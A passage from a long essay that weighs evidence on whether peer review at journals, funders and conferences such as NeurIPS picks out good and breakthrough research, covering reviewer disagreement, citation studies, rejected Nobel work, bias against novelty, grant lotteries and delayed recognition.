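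The pool is right well over half the time, so it meets Kurvers and colleagues' condition on average accuracy. The ranking fails because the errors fall on the same 20 questions. A crank who did equally well on the routine questions but rejected 20 things the field had right would also agree with his colleagues 66% of the time. Nobody could tell him apart, from the answers alone, from an expert who correctly rejected 20 things the field had wrong.

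If the pioneer were a model in a triplet with two of her colleagues, both would vote her the worst. Disagreeing with them would not lower her score on the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio, but they would score equally well if they were consistently wrong. Her score would also fall if she made her discovery between the first set of ratings and the second.

The surprisingly popular rule can select a minority's answer, but only if the minority is larger than respondents predicted. If 1% of geologists had accepted Wegener's moving continents and the average geologist had guessed 2%, the rule would have backed fixed continents. If nobody else had heard of the idea and everyone had guessed zero, Wegener's single vote would have made it surprisingly popular, but a single vote for a false idea, such as a hollow earth, would have had the same effect.

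## The case for trusting peer review

Peer review requires experts to read work before judging it, whereas a novice who counts how many geologists agree with Wegener may be counting people who haven't read his evidence. A journal, funder or conference asks people who work in the field to study a manuscript or proposal, and accepts it only if the reviewers think it is good enough. A novice can then check whether the work was accepted without having to evaluate its arguments.

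Trusting peer review is compatible with Socrates's argument in *Charmides*. If only a doctor can pick out a doctor, patients should let doctors do the picking. Novices still have to decide whether to trust the institution, but they decide once rather than for every expert. Governments and charities already rely heavily on peer review. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that funders use it to award more than 95% of academic medical research money.

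### How the institutions choose

A journal editor reads each manuscript first and may reject it without consulting anyone, which is called a desk rejection. She sends the rest to a few referees, who recommend for or against publication, and then she decides.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, uses panels of scientists to judge grant applications. Up to three members read and score each application. The panel drops the weakest 40 to 50% without discussion and debates the rest, which every member then scores in private. The NIH converts the average score into a percentile, so a percentile of 5 puts an application in the panel's best 5%. It then funds applications mostly in order, starting with the best, until the money runs out.

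NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, received 9,122 papers in 2021 and accepted about a quarter. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 8,000 unpaid reviewers read papers without seeing the authors' names. Authors could reply to the reviews, and an "area chair" then weighed everything and recommended a decision.

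### Do better scores predict better work?

Accepted work usually does better than rejected work, partly because acceptance itself helps. A grant pays for the experiments that lead to papers, and a famous journal brings readers. A fair test of reviewers has to separate their ability to predict success from the effect of acceptance.

Matt Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, discusses several attempts to test whether peer reviewers' scores predict how well research turns out. The largest is by the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015), who studied 137,215 grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. All the projects were funded, so getting funded can't explain why some did better than others. A score about 10 points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications.

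NIH reviewers know who the applicants are, so they could have got this result just by favouring people with long publication lists. When Li and Agha compared grants that the same panel scored in the same year, the gap in citations was about 20%. It fell to 15% when they adjusted for the applicants' earlier publications and citations, and hardly changed when they also adjusted for career stage, past grants and university. So a novice could not have predicted most of the gap from the applicants' CVs.

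The scores also predicted outstanding papers. Clancy notes that a top-scoring proposal was about twice as likely as one at the 10th percentile to produce a paper among the most cited 0.1%. He doesn't find this very impressive, and thinks the difference might have been about tenfold if reviewers were really accurate.

The 2009 stimulus bill created another, unintended test when the NIH spent $1.7 billion of it on proposals that it would normally have turned down. As Clancy reports, Park, Lee and Kim found that normally funded projects produced 13% more publications than the stimulus projects. Normally funded projects also had a 7% chance of producing one of the most cited 5% of papers, compared with 4% for the stimulus projects. The odds of such a paper were therefore about 1.8 times as high for a project that made the usual cut as for one that missed it. If the stimulus grants were also shorter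 or smaller, some of that gap came from the difference in funding.

Journals are harder to study, because a rejected paper may disappear. But economists often post drafts before publication, so others can cite a paper that no journal has accepted. Card and DellaVigna (2020), in *What Do Editors Maximize?*, matched submissions at four leading economics journals to their later citations. Clancy puts the sample at about 30,000 papers, mostly from 2004 to 2013. Referees' recommendations strongly predicted citations, and editors followed them closely.

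Card and DellaVigna accounted for the effect of acceptance in their model. They also followed the rejected papers, and those with better reports still got more citations. The prestige of the journal that rejected them can't explain that. But a rejected paper with good reports probably ends up in a better journal than one with bad reports, so some of its extra citations may come from that journal's prestige.

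### Good proposals are hard to rank

Li and Agha included many grants with scores that would not win funding today. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) kept only the 102,740 grants from the same data with scores of 20 or better. They argue that this is the range that matters, because the NIH seldom funds grants with worse scores and some of its institutes set the cutoff at around 10.

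Within this range, scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how productive the grants were. If you picked one grant at random from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 334 were never cited.

The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. In Fang and colleagues' own figures, a score 10 points worse went with about 96 fewer citations, when the median was 128. That average difference is large, but grants with identical scores varied so much that scores hardly help anyone compare two individual grants. A funder that chooses thousands of projects will still gain a lot from using them.

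Some of the 96 citations may be due to the dates of the grants. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while the cutoff for funding became stricter, so newer grants tend to have both better scores and more citations. Li and Agha avoided this problem by comparing grants from the same year. Clancy also prefers their method because it measures citations proportionally, so a few hugely cited grants don't dominate the result.

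Both teams could study only funded proposals. A university would have the same problem if it tested whether its entrance exam predicts degree results using only the students it admitted. Those students all have high exam marks, so differences in marks can't explain much. If scores and outcomes both followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.19 among all applicants would shrink to about 0.09 among the best-scoring fifth, which is roughly what Fang and colleagues found. This is only a rough guide, because citations don't follow a bell curve. But even a correlation of 0.19 would mean that scores accounted for less than 4% of the variation in outcomes.

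Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers should just identify the top 20% of proposals, and that the NIH could then choose among them by lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council had already adopted a lottery for one of its grant programmes.

### Reviewers who disagree

Predictions are weak partly because reviewers disagree about the same proposal. Hesselberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and calculated the reliability of a single review, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across funders. The rest of the variation came from who reviewed an application and from chance.

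Averaging several reviews helps. If one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.23 and three or four reviewers, as at the Norwegian Research Council, the reliability of the average score is about 0.5. Researchers often treat 0.75 as good, and the four funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach it.

Removing harsh or lenient reviewers would not reduce disagreement much, because only about 3% of the variation in disagreement came from reviewers' consistent habits. Using specialists might not help either. Hesselberg and colleagues expected outside experts chosen for their knowledge of the topic to agree more than panel members, but the experts' disagreement was about 15% larger. The experts may have noticed problems that other reviewers missed, or they may have received the most complex applications.

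Reliability can be low even when reviewers give an application similar scores. On the funders' scale of 1 to 7, a typical reviewer's score was only 0.57 points from the application's average. Reliability was low partly because the applications' averages were also close together.

This may help explain an apparent exception. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of European Union research grants, reports very high agreement between experts, even before they met to discuss the proposals. It suggests that this is partly because the proposals were so good. Reviewers who give nearly every proposal a high mark will agree with one another without helping a funder choose between them.

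Reviewers seem to find it easier to agree on what to reject than on what to fund. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time about whether one of the poorer applications deserved funding, but only 33–35% of the time about one of the best. Because few applications were good enough to fund, agreement on the good ones was less likely by chance alone, but most funders are in the same situation.

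Disagreement among reviewers can't fully explain why their scores predict so little. An average score with a reliability of 0.5 could in principle correlate at about 0.7 with true quality. The correlations with citations are far lower, so either reviewers share some mistakes or citations measure quality poorly.

### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS organisers have twice measured how much a paper's outcome depends on who reviews it. In 2014, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran that year's selection, gave about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated this in 2021 with more papers, without telling the reviewers.

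| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

If two committees each accept a fraction p of the papers at random, they will disagree on 2p(1 − p) of them. In 2021, p was 0.227, so random committees would have disagreed on 35.1% of the papers. The real committees disagreed less often, but about half of the accepted papers would have been different with another set of reviewers.

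Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. When the chairs who handled these papers saw the other committee's reviews, they said in 48% of their answers that the paper could have gone either way, and in 45% that they stood by their own decision. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite verdicts. The experiment may have exaggerated the disagreement slightly, since some authors put more effort into answering whichever set of reviewers seemed more likely to accept their paper.

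The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One picked 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary.

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) reanalyzed the review scores of the 2014 papers. They split each score into the paper's quality as reviewers in general saw it, the reviewer's usual harshness or leniency, and that reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. After they adjusted for harshness and leniency, about half of the remaining variation came from personal opinion.

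Cortes and Lawrence also checked how often other researchers had cited the papers after seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between scores and citations was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. They traced 680 of the rejected papers, and among those the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

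The accepted papers had all scored fairly well, so the entrance exam problem explains some of this. If scores were equally informative across the whole range, a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers would imply one of about 0.15 among the accepted ones. The actual correlation was lower, but its standard error was 0.05, so the reviewers could have had some ability to rank good papers. It is also compatible with the correlation of 0.09 among well-scored NIH grants, which was detectable only because there were 100,000 grants.

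NeurIPS has grown a great deal since these experiments, reaching 21,575 submissions in 2025, according to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026). In *The Review Lottery*, Feilian Huang (2026) counts the 2014 and 2021 experiments as the only direct measurements so far. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a proposal for redesigning conference review, still relies on them.

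Feilian Huang instead estimated the disagreement from public reviews at ICLR, another machine learning conference, by separating each paper's quality from reviewers' noise and then simulating two committees. The estimates were 20–25% between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend. They may be too low, because when Huang checked the method against NeurIPS 2021, assuming four reviewers per paper, it gave 21.9% for papers that got a decision, compared with the 26.6% measured in the experiment. The ICLR estimates give no sign that review has become much more random as conferences have grown, but they are no substitute for another experiment.

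### What citations leave out

Citations show that other researchers used or at least mentioned a paper, but not that it was right, and a notorious mistake can have many citations. Cortes and Lawrence point out that citations also miss work that mainly influences industry or government policy.

Reviewers may not be trying to predict citations. Clancy describes a study by Teplitskiy and Bakanic that found no significant link between review scores and citations for 167 articles published in the *American Sociological Review* in the 1970s. Only about 20% of the reviewers' positive comments and 6% of their negative ones were about the choice of topic. Most were general impressions or comments on the argument. A referee who catches a faulty proof has done her job well, even if the paper would never have been cited.

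At NeurIPS in 2014, reviewers also had to say whether a paper might have a major impact. Their answers had a correlation of 0.16 with the citations of accepted papers, higher than the correlation for their quality scores. The reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had a still higher correlation, 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence guess that clearly written papers make reviewers more confident and are also easier to cite.

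These problems mostly make reviewers look worse than they are, but judging them by citations can also make them look better. Reviewers share their field's fashions and mistakes with the colleagues who will later cite the work or ignore it. If a panel of geologists had given Wegener a terrible score in the 1920s, and their colleagues had then refused to cite him, the score would have looked like an excellent prediction for decades.

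### What a score is worth, and how to find out

A novice who wants to avoid bad work has good reason to prefer work that has passed review. At NeurIPS in 2021, a paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first had rejected. Acceptance is fairly strong evidence of what other experts would think, but weaker evidence of how the work will turn out. A novice choosing between two accepted papers or two funded projects should pay very little attention to their scores.

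Hesselberg and colleagues say that the most direct way to measure a panel's reliability is to send the same applications to independent panels, though they think this is usually too expensive. It would also show only whether the panels agreed. To test whether they were right, a funder could support a random sample of all the proposals it receives, including those its reviewers disliked, and treat them all equally. Years later, other scientists could try to repeat the main results, and judges who had not seen the reviewers' scores could rate how important the work was. If the true correlation between the scores and these later outcomes is about 0.19, roughly 215 grants would give the funder an 80% chance of detecting it, but many of those grants would go to proposals that its own reviewers thought were bad.

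NeurIPS unintentionally ran a simpler version in 2021, when it accepted nearly every paper that two committees had reviewed and at least one had recommended. Both committees had recommended 99 of the accepted papers, and only one had recommended the other 199. All of them appeared at the same conference, and the reviews from both committees are public. Anyone could now check whether the papers with two recommendations have held up better, but with so few papers, the comparison would probably detect only a difference of about a third of a standard deviation or more.

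## Whether peer review turns away the best new work

Reviewers who are good at spotting poor work may still turn away the best. In *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, Siler, Lee and Bero (2014) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals: *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*. The journals accepted 62 manuscripts and rejected 946. At least one of the journals desk-rejected 722 of the 946, without sending them to reviewers. Other journals later published 757 of the rejected manuscripts, so the researchers could compare their citation counts.

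On average, the three journals chose well. The papers they accepted got more citations than the ones they rejected, and papers rejected after review got more than papers rejected without it. Clancy reports that among 89 papers that were reviewed and rejected, those with better referee scores tended to get more citations later, though the correlation was weak. Among 40 that were reviewed and accepted, the correlation was too weak to distinguish from chance.

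However, the journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, roughly the top 2%, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers. Siler and colleagues say this raises the concern that peer review is badly suited to recognising the most important ideas.

### What a lottery would have done

The journals accepted 62 of 1,008 manuscripts, or about 6%. If they had drawn the winners from a hat, the chance of rejecting all 14 would have been about

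(1 − 62/1,008)^14 = 41%.

If the lottery had included only the 808 manuscripts that eventually appeared in a journal, the chance would have been about 32%. Journals that reject 94% of submissions will usually reject any particular paper, including a great one, so the finding is not evidence that these journals were worse than a lottery at spotting the best papers.

The count also stops at 14 because the journals accepted the 15th most cited paper, as Clancy notes, and not because anyone chose that cutoff in advance. If the journals had picked 62 of the 808 papers at random, the most cited paper they picked would on average rank about 13th.

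The finding still reflects badly on the journals, which were supposed to do better than a lottery. If their judgments and the papers' later citations followed a joint normal distribution, the chance of missing all 14 would depend on the correlation between the two, roughly as follows.

| Correlation between the journals' judgment and later citations | Chance of rejecting all 14 |
|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 41% |
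| 0.1 | 24% |
| 0.2 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% |

The result is over 300 times as likely under a lottery as under a correlation of 0.5, but only about four times as likely as under a correlation of 0.2. A correlation of 0.2 would also put the accepted papers about 0.4 standard deviations above the average submission, which fits the journals' success on average. It is close to the 0.19 that would roughly explain the NIH grant results.

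Alternatively, the journals may have been fairly good at judging ordinary papers and unusually bad at judging exceptional ones. The table is based on the assumption that their judgment was equally informative at every level of quality, and 14 papers are too few to test that. The accepted papers also had an advantage, because a paper in *The Lancet* gets more readers than the same paper would elsewhere. None of them reached the top 14 despite this, which suggests that the journals' judgment was slightly worse than the table implies.

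Editors rejected 722 of the 946 rejected manuscripts at the desk, so a random 14 of the 946 would include about 11 desk rejections, close to the 12 found here. Editors may be especially likely to turn away unusual work, but this figure is hardly evidence of it.

### What the journals were looking for

Citations may also be the wrong measure of what the journals missed. Theodora Bloom, the *BMJ*'s executive editor, replied to the study in a post on the journal's blog, *Peer review and gatekeeping* (2014). She writes that the journal's research editors look for work that could change clinical practice and will interest a broad range of readers, and don't try to select papers that will be highly cited. *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014) reports that the study's researchers also acknowledge that some of the rejected manuscripts may have been better suited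 to specialist journals.

Bloom also separates two jobs that people tend to lump together as peer review. The first is checking whether a study was done properly and whether its conclusions follow, which only specialists can do. The second is choosing the papers that seem most interesting or important for a journal's readers, which editors do. Since editors alone made the desk rejections, she thinks critics are wrong to blame peer review for them.

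She is right that referees can't be blamed for papers they never saw. But an author whose paper is rejected after two days won't care much who rejected it, and the question here is how well journals choose important work. Editors don't seem to make that choice very consistently. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* reports that when several editors of the same journal independently screened the same submissions, they agreed only modestly, differing mainly over subjective criteria such as novelty and fit.

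Rejected papers can also look worse than they are because they usually end up in less prominent journals. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reduces this problem by comparing rejected papers with others in the journal that eventually published them. On average, the rejected papers had only 40% as many citations as that journal's median paper. This suggests the journals that rejected them were mostly right, if citations are a fair measure. But this result is about typical rejected papers, and it is weak evidence about the few that turned out to be outstanding.

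### How a useful filter misses the best paper

Peer review can greatly raise the average quality of accepted papers and still often reject the best one. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers whose quality follows a bell curve, and its reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality, which is higher than most of the evidence suggests. If the journal accepts the 100 papers with the highest scores, their average quality will be 0.88 standard deviations above that of all submissions.

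The best of 1,000 papers is typically about 3.24 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.5, its expected score is only half that, or 1.62. The cutoff for the top 10% is a score of 1.28, so the best paper has little room for bad luck. Its actual score will vary around 1.62 with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²), or 0.87. The chance that it falls below the cutoff is therefore

Φ((1.28 − 1.62) ÷ 0.87) = 35%,

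where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. If the journal accepts only 1% of papers, the cutoff rises to 2.33 and the best paper is rejected 79% of the time.

| Correlation of scores with quality | Average quality, top 10% accepted | Best paper rejected | Average quality, top 1% accepted | Best paper rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 74% | 0.53 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 35% | 1.33 | 79% |
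| 0.7 | 1.23 | 8% | 1.87 | 53% |

(Average quality is in standard deviations above the average submission.)

The best paper in this example loses because it competes with hundreds of good ones, a few of which get lucky scores, even though nobody is incompetent or biased against original work. A more selective journal publishes better papers on average but is more likely to miss the best one. Esarey (2017) simulated several systems of peer review in *Does Peer Review Identify the Best Papers?* and reached a similar conclusion. Chance played a strong role in all of them, and an average reader would have judged most accepted papers to be below the journal's standard.

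When a journal mistakenly rejects excellent new work, the harm is limited because an author can try another journal. If three journals each had a 35% chance of rejecting the best paper, and their mistakes were independent, all three would reject it only about 4% of the time. Real journals share some of their mistakes, so the figure would be higher. Still, Clancy reports that none of the highly cited papers Siler and colleagues followed took more than 500 days to appear elsewhere. By contrast, a scientist who is refused a grant may never do the research.

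### Rejected work that won the Nobel Prize

The best-known evidence against peer review is stories of great discoveries that journals rejected. For *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries*, Campanario (2009) searched autobiographies, Nobel lectures and interviews for such stories. He found 24 future laureates who had trouble with editors or referees over work that later earned them the prize, and 19 whose discoveries other scientists met with scepticism.

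In two of these cases he reproduces the journal's letter, so readers don't have to rely only on the laureate's memory. One is *Nature*'s June 1937 letter to the biochemist Hans Krebs, who had submitted the first report of the citric acid cycle, a series of reactions that cells use to release energy. *Nature* replied that it had enough letters to fill its columns for seven or eight weeks, and offered to keep his until the congestion eased. Krebs instead sent it to *Enzymologia*, which published it within two months. He later called *Nature*'s reply a "rejection or semi-rejection", his first after more than fifty papers.

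*Nature*'s editors seem not to have noticed how important Krebs's paper was, and an anonymous writer for the journal later acknowledged the mistake. But nothing in the rejection letter suggests that anyone thought Krebs was wrong, and he may have lost no time by publishing elsewhere.

The other letter is a clearer refusal. Solomon Berson and Rosalyn Yalow had evidence that patients treated with insulin developed a blood protein that bound the insulin. *Science* and the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* both rejected their paper. The second journal published it in 1956 after they agreed to change some of its content, and Yalow shared a Nobel Prize in 1977.

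Referees rejected the other papers for various reasons. One biochemistry journal rejected Arne Tiselius's work on separating proteins with an electric field as too "physical". A referee found the first account of the scanning tunnelling microscope "not interesting enough". The *Journal of Chemical Physics* twice rejected Richard Ernst's paper on a faster form of magnetic resonance as not original enough. Ernst later admitted that he and his co-author had not foreseen how much it would change the field, so it would be harsh to blame the referees for missing it.

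Some rejections were helpful. *Physical Review Letters* turned down Robert Laughlin's first theory of the fractional quantum Hall effect because a referee had found mistakes in it. A journal told Frank Macfarlane Burnet that his paper on antibodies lacked experimental support, and he collected more data.

These stories show that reviewers sometimes reject outstanding work, but not how often. Calculating a rate would require a list of all the papers that deserved a Nobel Prize, with every journal each was sent to and what the journal decided. Campanario looked only for cases in which something had gone wrong. Laureates whose papers were accepted without difficulty had less to report, and scientists who gave up after a rejection never became laureates. Campanario acknowledges that his sample is not systematic and that his results can't be generalised to all laureates.

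Even a survey may not help much if few people answer it. Campanario and Acedo wrote to 815 researchers who had written highly cited articles, and PLOS quotes their results. Only 132 replied, and 47 of those said they had experienced no problems with referees, editors or other scientists. The other 85 are 64% of those who replied. But the share of all 815 who had met resistance could be anywhere from 10%, if none of those who didn't reply had, to 94%, if all of them had. Researchers with a grievance were probably more likely to write back.

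A reliable rejection rate for breakthrough papers would also need to be compared with the rate for other papers. Suppose a journal rejected 60% of future Nobel Prize papers and 94% of everything else. It would still be a very good judge despite rejecting most of the prize-winning papers, because it would accept them at more than six times the rate of the others.

### Whether reviewers dislike novelty

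Random error could explain everything so far. If reviewers also mark work down because it is new, breakthroughs will do worse than they would from random error alone.

In 1980, Mario Capecchi asked the NIH for money to test whether scientists could alter a chosen gene in mammalian cells. Reviewers refused because they thought the new DNA had almost no chance of finding its match in the cell. Campanario includes the rejection among his cases because Capecchi later won a Nobel Prize for the work. The reviewers' objection seemed reasonable, though, and most proposals that specialists think almost impossible probably do fail.

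In an experiment with grant proposals at an American medical school, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues assigned evaluators to proposals at random instead of letting them choose. The evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, and also to proposals close to their own expertise. Because assignment was random, the novel proposals didn't score badly just because they got harsher reviewers, but some of them may have been weaker.

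Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan studied published papers instead. They counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to become very highly cited in the long run, but they tended to appear in less prestigious journals. This is consistent with top journals undervaluing novelty. But Wang and colleagues could not see where researchers had first submitted their papers, and those with unusual papers might not have tried journals like *Nature*.

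Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues studied submissions to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. They measured a manuscript's novelty by how unusual its combinations of references were, and found that editors were more likely to accept the more novel manuscripts.

These findings can all be true. Grant reviewers have to guess whether an idea will work, while journal referees can look at the results, so reviewers could reasonably be more cautious about an untested idea than about a surprising finding. Authors may also avoid sending their strangest papers to journals they expect to reject them, which would make submissions look less novel than the research being done.

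Another weakness is that the measures of novelty rely on which journals a paper cites. A paper that cites journals from two distant fields may be a breakthrough or a confused mixture, and a paper that overturns its field may cite the same journals as everyone else. Wegener's case for moving continents might well have scored as novel because it drew on several sciences, but a crank's theory might have scored as novel for the same reason.

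Lower scores or higher acceptance rates for novel work don't show whether reviewers are biased, because novel work could deserve lower scores if more of it fails, or higher scores if it is better on average. A better test is to compare novel and conventional proposals that received the same score. If a funder supported both and the novel proposals did better, reviewers must have scored the novel ones too low. Teplitskiy's finding therefore doesn't rule out a bias against novelty, since novel manuscripts may have deserved an even larger advantage than they got.

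I think the evidence is better for a penalty on untested ideas than on finished papers, but it rests heavily on a single experiment.

### Funding people, drawing lots and letting one reviewer decide

A funder that worries about missing breakthroughs could select scientists rather than projects. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared life scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished ones who relied on NIH grants. The institute supports people for several years, tolerates early failures and lets them change direction. Its scientists produced more highly cited papers than the comparison group, but also more papers that did badly, as one would expect if they took more risks.

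This is probably the most encouraging evidence for any of the remedies, but nobody assigned the scientists to funders at random. The institute picks its own investigators, and it may have seen promise in them that their publication lists didn't show. Its investigators also got the money and the freedom together, so a funder can't learn from the comparison which of them mattered. And choosing people by their past achievements does little for someone as unknown as Ramanujan was when he wrote to Hardy.

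Partial lotteries, like the one Fang and colleagues suggested for the best 20% of NIH proposals, take the opposite approach and require less from reviewers. On the same assumptions as before, with enough money for 10% of 1,000 proposals, such a lottery would fund fewer breakthroughs, although some people hope it would fund more.

| Correlation of scores with quality | Best proposal funded by score | Best proposal funded by partial lottery |
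|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 41% |

The lottery discards whatever the reviewers know about the finalists. If they know very little, as the NIH data suggest, the funder loses little by drawing lots and may save its reviewers a lot of work. A lottery would find more breakthroughs only if the reviewers ranked the finalists worse than chance would, for example by putting the novel proposals at the bottom. It would not help a novel proposal that never reached the final 20%.

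Other schemes let a single enthusiastic reviewer approve a proposal even if the rest dislike it. Suppose three reviewers score two proposals, and the first gets 10, 4 and 4 while the second gets 7, 7 and 7. The second would win on its average score, but under these schemes the reviewer who gave the 10 can get the first one funded. It could be a brilliant idea that only that reviewer understood.

A proposal that only one reviewer rates highly could also be a bad idea that the reviewer overrated. If reviewers' errors are independent and equally large, the average score is a better guide than the highest. For example, if three reviewers' average score has a correlation of 0.5 with quality, a funder that can support 10% of 1,000 proposals will reject the best one about 35% of the time when it ranks them by average score. The funder will reject it about 50% of the time if it ranks them by highest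 score, because many ordinary proposals get one score that is far too generous.

A reviewer who champions a proposal is worth listening to if she knows something the other reviewers don't. That is plausible for work that crosses two fields, where perhaps only one reviewer understands the difficult part. A funder could test this by recording every reviewer's score, funding some proposals that had a champion and others that had the same average score but no champion, and comparing their results.

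### Following proposals that reviewers rejected

A funder that supported proposals regardless of their scores could also find out how many breakthroughs its reviewers miss. Partial lotteries don't provide this information, because they exclude the proposals that reviewers liked least.

Breakthroughs are rare, so such a trial would need far more grants than the 215 or so that could show whether scores predict outcomes in general. Suppose a breakthrough is a project in the top 1%, the funder supports 1,000 proposals chosen at random, and reviewers would normally have approved the best-scoring 10%. If their scores had no correlation with quality, they would have approved about one of the ten breakthroughs. With a correlation of 0.5, they would have approved about five, and the difference would probably be obvious. But with a correlation of 0.2, they would have approved about two, which could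 easily happen by luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting that smaller difference, the funder would need nearly 60 breakthroughs, which means almost 6,000 grants.

Starting with journals would be much cheaper, because the research already exists. An editor could send referees a random sample of the papers she was about to desk-reject, without telling them her decision. Their reports would show how often specialists disagreed with her, but not who was right. To find that out, she would have to keep a list of the papers, including those no journal published, and ask other experts to judge them ten years later without knowing which ones she had turned down.

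## Why some discoveries are recognised late

Some scientists think a paper's importance often takes more than ten years to show, so an editor who re-examines rejected papers after ten years may miss some important ones. In *Sleeping Beauties in science*, the Dutch research evaluator Anthony van Raan (2004) reports that researchers sometimes tell evaluators that a neglected paper of theirs is ahead of its time. He calls this the "Mendel syndrome", after Gregor Mendel, whose experiments on heredity in plants took 34 years to be recognised. To find out how often such claims could be true, van Raan counted "sleeping beauties", papers that go almost unnoticed for years and then suddenly attract many citations.

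In one study, a paper counted as recognised late if it averaged no more than two citations a year for five to ten years and then received at least 21 in the next four. Of about a million papers from 1988, 359 met this standard after ten years of few citations, or roughly one in 2,800. The study's most extreme case was a 1986 physics paper by Larry Romans, which no other scientist cited for ten years. It then received 64 citations in the next four.

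*The Myth of Delayed Recognition* (Glänzel and Garfield, 2004) reports a similar count and concludes more bluntly that nearly all significant research attracts plenty of citations within three to five years. Among 450,000 papers from 1980, it found 60 that received few citations in their first five years and then became highly cited over the next 15. Comparing the 60 with all papers makes late recognition look rarer than it is among important ones, since most papers never become highly cited. But even if only 1% of the 450,000 did, the late ones would be just one in 75 of those. A more serious problem is that the count stops 20 years after publication, so it would miss anything recognised as late as Mendel's work.

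Small changes in the thresholds can also change whether a paper counts as recognised late. Mir and Ausloos (2025), in *Forsaking your own*, found that Eugene Garfield's 1980 essay on delayed recognition had only 10 citations from other people by the end of 2004, then received 20 between 2007 and 2010. They call it a sleeping beauty by van Raan's standard, although van Raan's lowest class started at 21 citations. The essay also fails a test Garfield proposed, which allows at most ten citations in the first decade, including self-citations, because he had cited it 16 times by 1990.

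### The beauty coefficient

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, replaced the thresholds with a single score, the beauty coefficient. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in the year it appeared to its citations in its best year, and add up how far the actual citations fall below that line:

B = Σ [c₀ + (c_m − c₀) × t/t_m − c_t] ÷ max(1, c_t), summed from t = 0 to t = t_m,

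where c_t is the number of citations in year t, t_m is the best year, and c_m is the number of citations in that year. Dividing by c_t lowers the score of a paper that had some early attention.

If a paper receives no citations in years 0 to 9 and 20 in year 10, the line rises by 2 a year. The paper falls short of the line by 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18 in year 9, and meets it in year 10. Each shortfall is divided by 1 because c_t is zero before the peak, so B is their sum, 90.

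Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22.4 million papers from the natural and social sciences, published between 1900 and 2011. The top 1% starts at a score of 33, the top 0.1% at about 90.5 (so a score of 90 just misses it), and the top 1,000 papers at 318. In this range, the number of papers at or above a given score falls about fivefold each time the score doubles, and no gap separates sleeping beauties from ordinary papers. They conclude that delayed recognition is a continuum and far from exceptional.

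Van Raan had already described his results as a continuous distribution, so the two studies differ less on the facts than on which papers count as sleeping beauties. According to Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* (2023), sleeping beauties are at least 100 times as common in the later study as in van Raan's. But the later study's score, B, has no cutoff, so that multiple depends entirely on the minimum score a reader chooses.

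Some high-scoring papers are also not what most people would call beauties. A paper that nobody cited for 61 years and then received three citations would score 90 too. If a paper received one citation in its first year and 4% more each year for a century, it would score about 215, well inside the top 0.1%, without any sudden revival. If the number of new papers also grew by 4% a year, that paper's citations would only have kept pace with the literature. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that comparing papers of different ages may be problematic.

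Chance also produces some late surges in citations. *A mathematical theory of citing* simulates scientists citing at random and shows a resulting citation history that looks like that of a premature discovery whose importance other scientists finally grasped. Chance is a less plausible explanation of the extreme cases. When Ke and colleagues reshuffled the citations between papers in a set of physics journals, the highest B was 30, compared with 1,722 in the real data. A model in which papers attract citations in proportion to those they already have also produced a maximum well below the real one.

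### Revivals in another field

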